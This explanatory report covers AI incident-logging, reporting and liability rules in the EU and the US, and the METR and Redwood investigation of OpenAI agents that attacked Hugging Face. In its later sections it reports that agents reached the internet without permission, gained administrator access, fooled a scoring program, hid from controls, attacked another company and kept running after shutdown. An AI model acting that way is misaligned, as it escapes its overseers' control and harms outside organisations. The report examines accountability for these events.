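Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

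*Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and *Article 26* requires the same of operators, which the Act calls deployers. That is much longer than the 30 days AI companies usually keep API customers' conversations. But if neither company controls a log, neither has to keep it.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't specify fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents. A log could therefore comply with the Act without recording that the mail-sorting agent passed on the forged invoice. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

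*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from confusion about who should check what. For example, a log might show that the finance director approved a payment but not whether she had seen the new account number.

### Which systems fall outside

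The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, changed the dates on which the logging and retention duties begin:

| System | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market on those dates | Only if their design changes significantly |
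| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Not covered, because separate safety laws apply |

The purchasing agent isn't in any of these groups, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and paying invoices isn't on its list.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Even if the purchasing agent were high-risk, its provider might not know whether a loss of €38,000 counted as serious harm to property.

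Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so providers probably have nothing to report under it yet.

The article also protects evidence. Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An operator that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider, whose product may be at fault, before it informs the authorities.

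Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, which already applies. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how they can meet it. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has done so. The time limits run from when a company becomes aware that its system or model was involved:

| Incident | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
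| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report under the code must identify the model, the harm and the chain of events, and describe the available evidence. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, they send a final report that analyzes the causes. They must keep their documentation of the incident for at least five years.

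The code doesn't require developers to keep every transcript in case an incident occurs. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission expects companies to track relevant information beforehand.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. The office can order a company to explain its system and to preserve any data needed to check compliance. Inspectors can enter business premises in the EU and copy records. They may use what they collect only to enforce the Act, so a victim who wants to sue can't rely on the office for that evidence.

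The EU AI Office's first big test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes how the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal questions about the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations this month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026)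 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
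- A catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

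Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

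OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If each set of rules had applied to the incident, these would have been the deadlines:

| Rules | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. The deadlines would not have led to earlier disclosure, because a reporting law can work only after somebody has traced the incident to the right company.

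The intrusion might not qualify in either state. Unless it led to injuries or catastrophic damage, only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI could argue that fooling a test's scoring program doesn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Regulators could reply that agents materially increase that risk when they hide from their developer's controls and attack another company.

Neither state requires developers to keep transcripts of their agents' runs. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a victim can't get one through a public records request. The reports are short, which protects sensitive details and makes them quick to write, but an investigator would need far more information to reconstruct an incident.

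### When a court can order disclosure

People harmed by a product often can't prove what went wrong because its maker has the evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to correct this. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

Suppose an AI agent that controls a family's heating switches it off during a frost, and a burst pipe floods the house. The family sues the agent's developer, and the case proceeds like this:

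1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, such as photographs of the damage and proof that the agent controlled the heating.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's transcript. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
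4. The developer can still try to prove that it wasn't.

The court can also require evidence in a form that people can easily understand. That could matter a great deal with agents, whose transcripts may run to millions of words.

The order covers only evidence that the developer has. If the developer deleted the transcript after 30 days under its normal policy, it may have nothing to withhold, so the presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply. The directive also lets the court presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer that expects its logs to be embarrassing may still prefer short retention periods.

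The furniture company couldn't use these rules. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss like the €38,000 payment.

### The crash data that Tesla held

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

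Within minutes the car sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers it couldn't find the file. An expert working for them recovered data from the car's computer, which showed that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then found it on its servers. The company said it had made a mistake and hadn't hidden anything on purpose.

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing file influenced the verdict.

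The victims' lawyers were lucky that the deleted file left recoverable traces on a computer they could examine. Someone harmed by an AI agent running on its developer's servers would have no such computer. The Tesla verdict also shows that a user's mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the maker. A court could likewise find both the furniture company and its AI provider partly at fault.

### Recorders in cars and aircraft

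Most new cars also carry an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. In the United States, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. Manufacturers must make sure a tool for reading it is sold commercially. A crash victim's lawyer can therefore get the basic facts without relying on the manufacturer's servers, although the recorder doesn't save everything that a system like Autopilot detected.

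The EU requires event data recorders in new cars but, to protect drivers' privacy, forbids the recorders to store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number. Investigators can still connect the data to a car because they find the recorder inside it, whereas an AI agent's log has no such physical link to the agent.

Aviation goes further by giving the evidence to an independent public body. After a serious accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the flight recorders for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reads them in its own laboratory. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer can send technical experts to help the NTSB, but not lawyers or insurers.

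The law also limits how the results can be published and used. The NTSB may not publish cockpit sound recordings, though it can release relevant parts of the transcript. Courts can't use its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. These limits encourage pilots and companies to speak openly. Victims still get the facts, but they have to prove fault themselves.

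### The terms of METR's access to OpenAI

No public body had comparable powers over the Hugging Face incident, so the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's permission. The terms were very different from those of an aviation investigation:

| | NTSB after a plane crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI |
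| Evidence | The NTSB takes charge of it | OpenAI supplied it, partly on request |
| Time | As long as the NTSB needs | Six days on site |
| Publication | The NTSB decides, within the law | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete. Six of the investigators' seven questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

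The agreement excluded some of the most important subjects: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. The investigators also couldn't test the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also controlled how fast they could work, raising their limit from 40 million tokens a minute at first to 400 million by the last visit.

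The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms can't be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, could remove material and can decide whether to invite the same people next time. They also object that the company gets good publicity from an outside review without facing questions about its own decisions. Some want a law giving a neutral body access after serious incidents, whether or not the company agrees.

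The public record has significant gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR only outlines the instructions. The public therefore can't read the first instruction in the chain.

METR defends the arrangement, arguing that outsiders should get access while a company is still investigating and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. The investigators spoke with nine of its researchers and read unredacted transcripts. If they had refused OpenAI's terms, the public would probably have had only the company's account of its agents' reasoning.

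But METR admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Aviation investigators don't face this problem, because an airline can't refuse to take part in the next investigation.

The critics' objections are strongest on the subjects that the agreement excluded. METR's findings about the agents rest on a lot of evidence, and several are unflattering to OpenAI. However, the report doesn't discuss OpenAI's safeguards, and that omission isn't evidence that they worked.

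### The argument over "rogue" agents

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to the common description of the agents in the incident as "rogue" or "misaligned" because it suggests that a machine made the important decisions. They argue that people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it."

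They set out a 64-day sequence of management decisions, which includes these:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down |
| 27 June | Traced a security alert to a test, and advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Found that agents had gained administrator access, made partial repairs and restarted the tests |
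| 23 July | Shut down the research models, three days after confirming their involvement |
| 29 July | Found one last copy still running |

Their account misleadingly describes the message board with about 1,200 agents under 27 June, but METR dates that board to 8 July. The later date arguably strengthens the account's argument, because the agents set up the board the day after OpenAI restarted the tests.

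Supporters of studying the agents' behaviour can reply that it is needed to prevent the next incident. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because they had impossible tasks and were trying to fool a scoring program, developers need to know that. The agents' reasoning can also help show whether managers could have foreseen the attack.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that this doesn't settle who is responsible. The furniture company couldn't escape blame just by calling its purchasing agent rogue, since somebody there decided to let it pay €50,000 without approval. To judge that decision, an investigator would need to know who set the limit, what warnings they had received and how they responded. The agent's transcript wouldn't include any of this.

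At OpenAI, the equivalent evidence would be the messages and meeting notes behind the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general, whose investigations Nguyen and colleagues list, are better placed to get these than METR was because they can issue subpoenas. Some of the records should exist, since the EU's code of practice asks developers to keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request.
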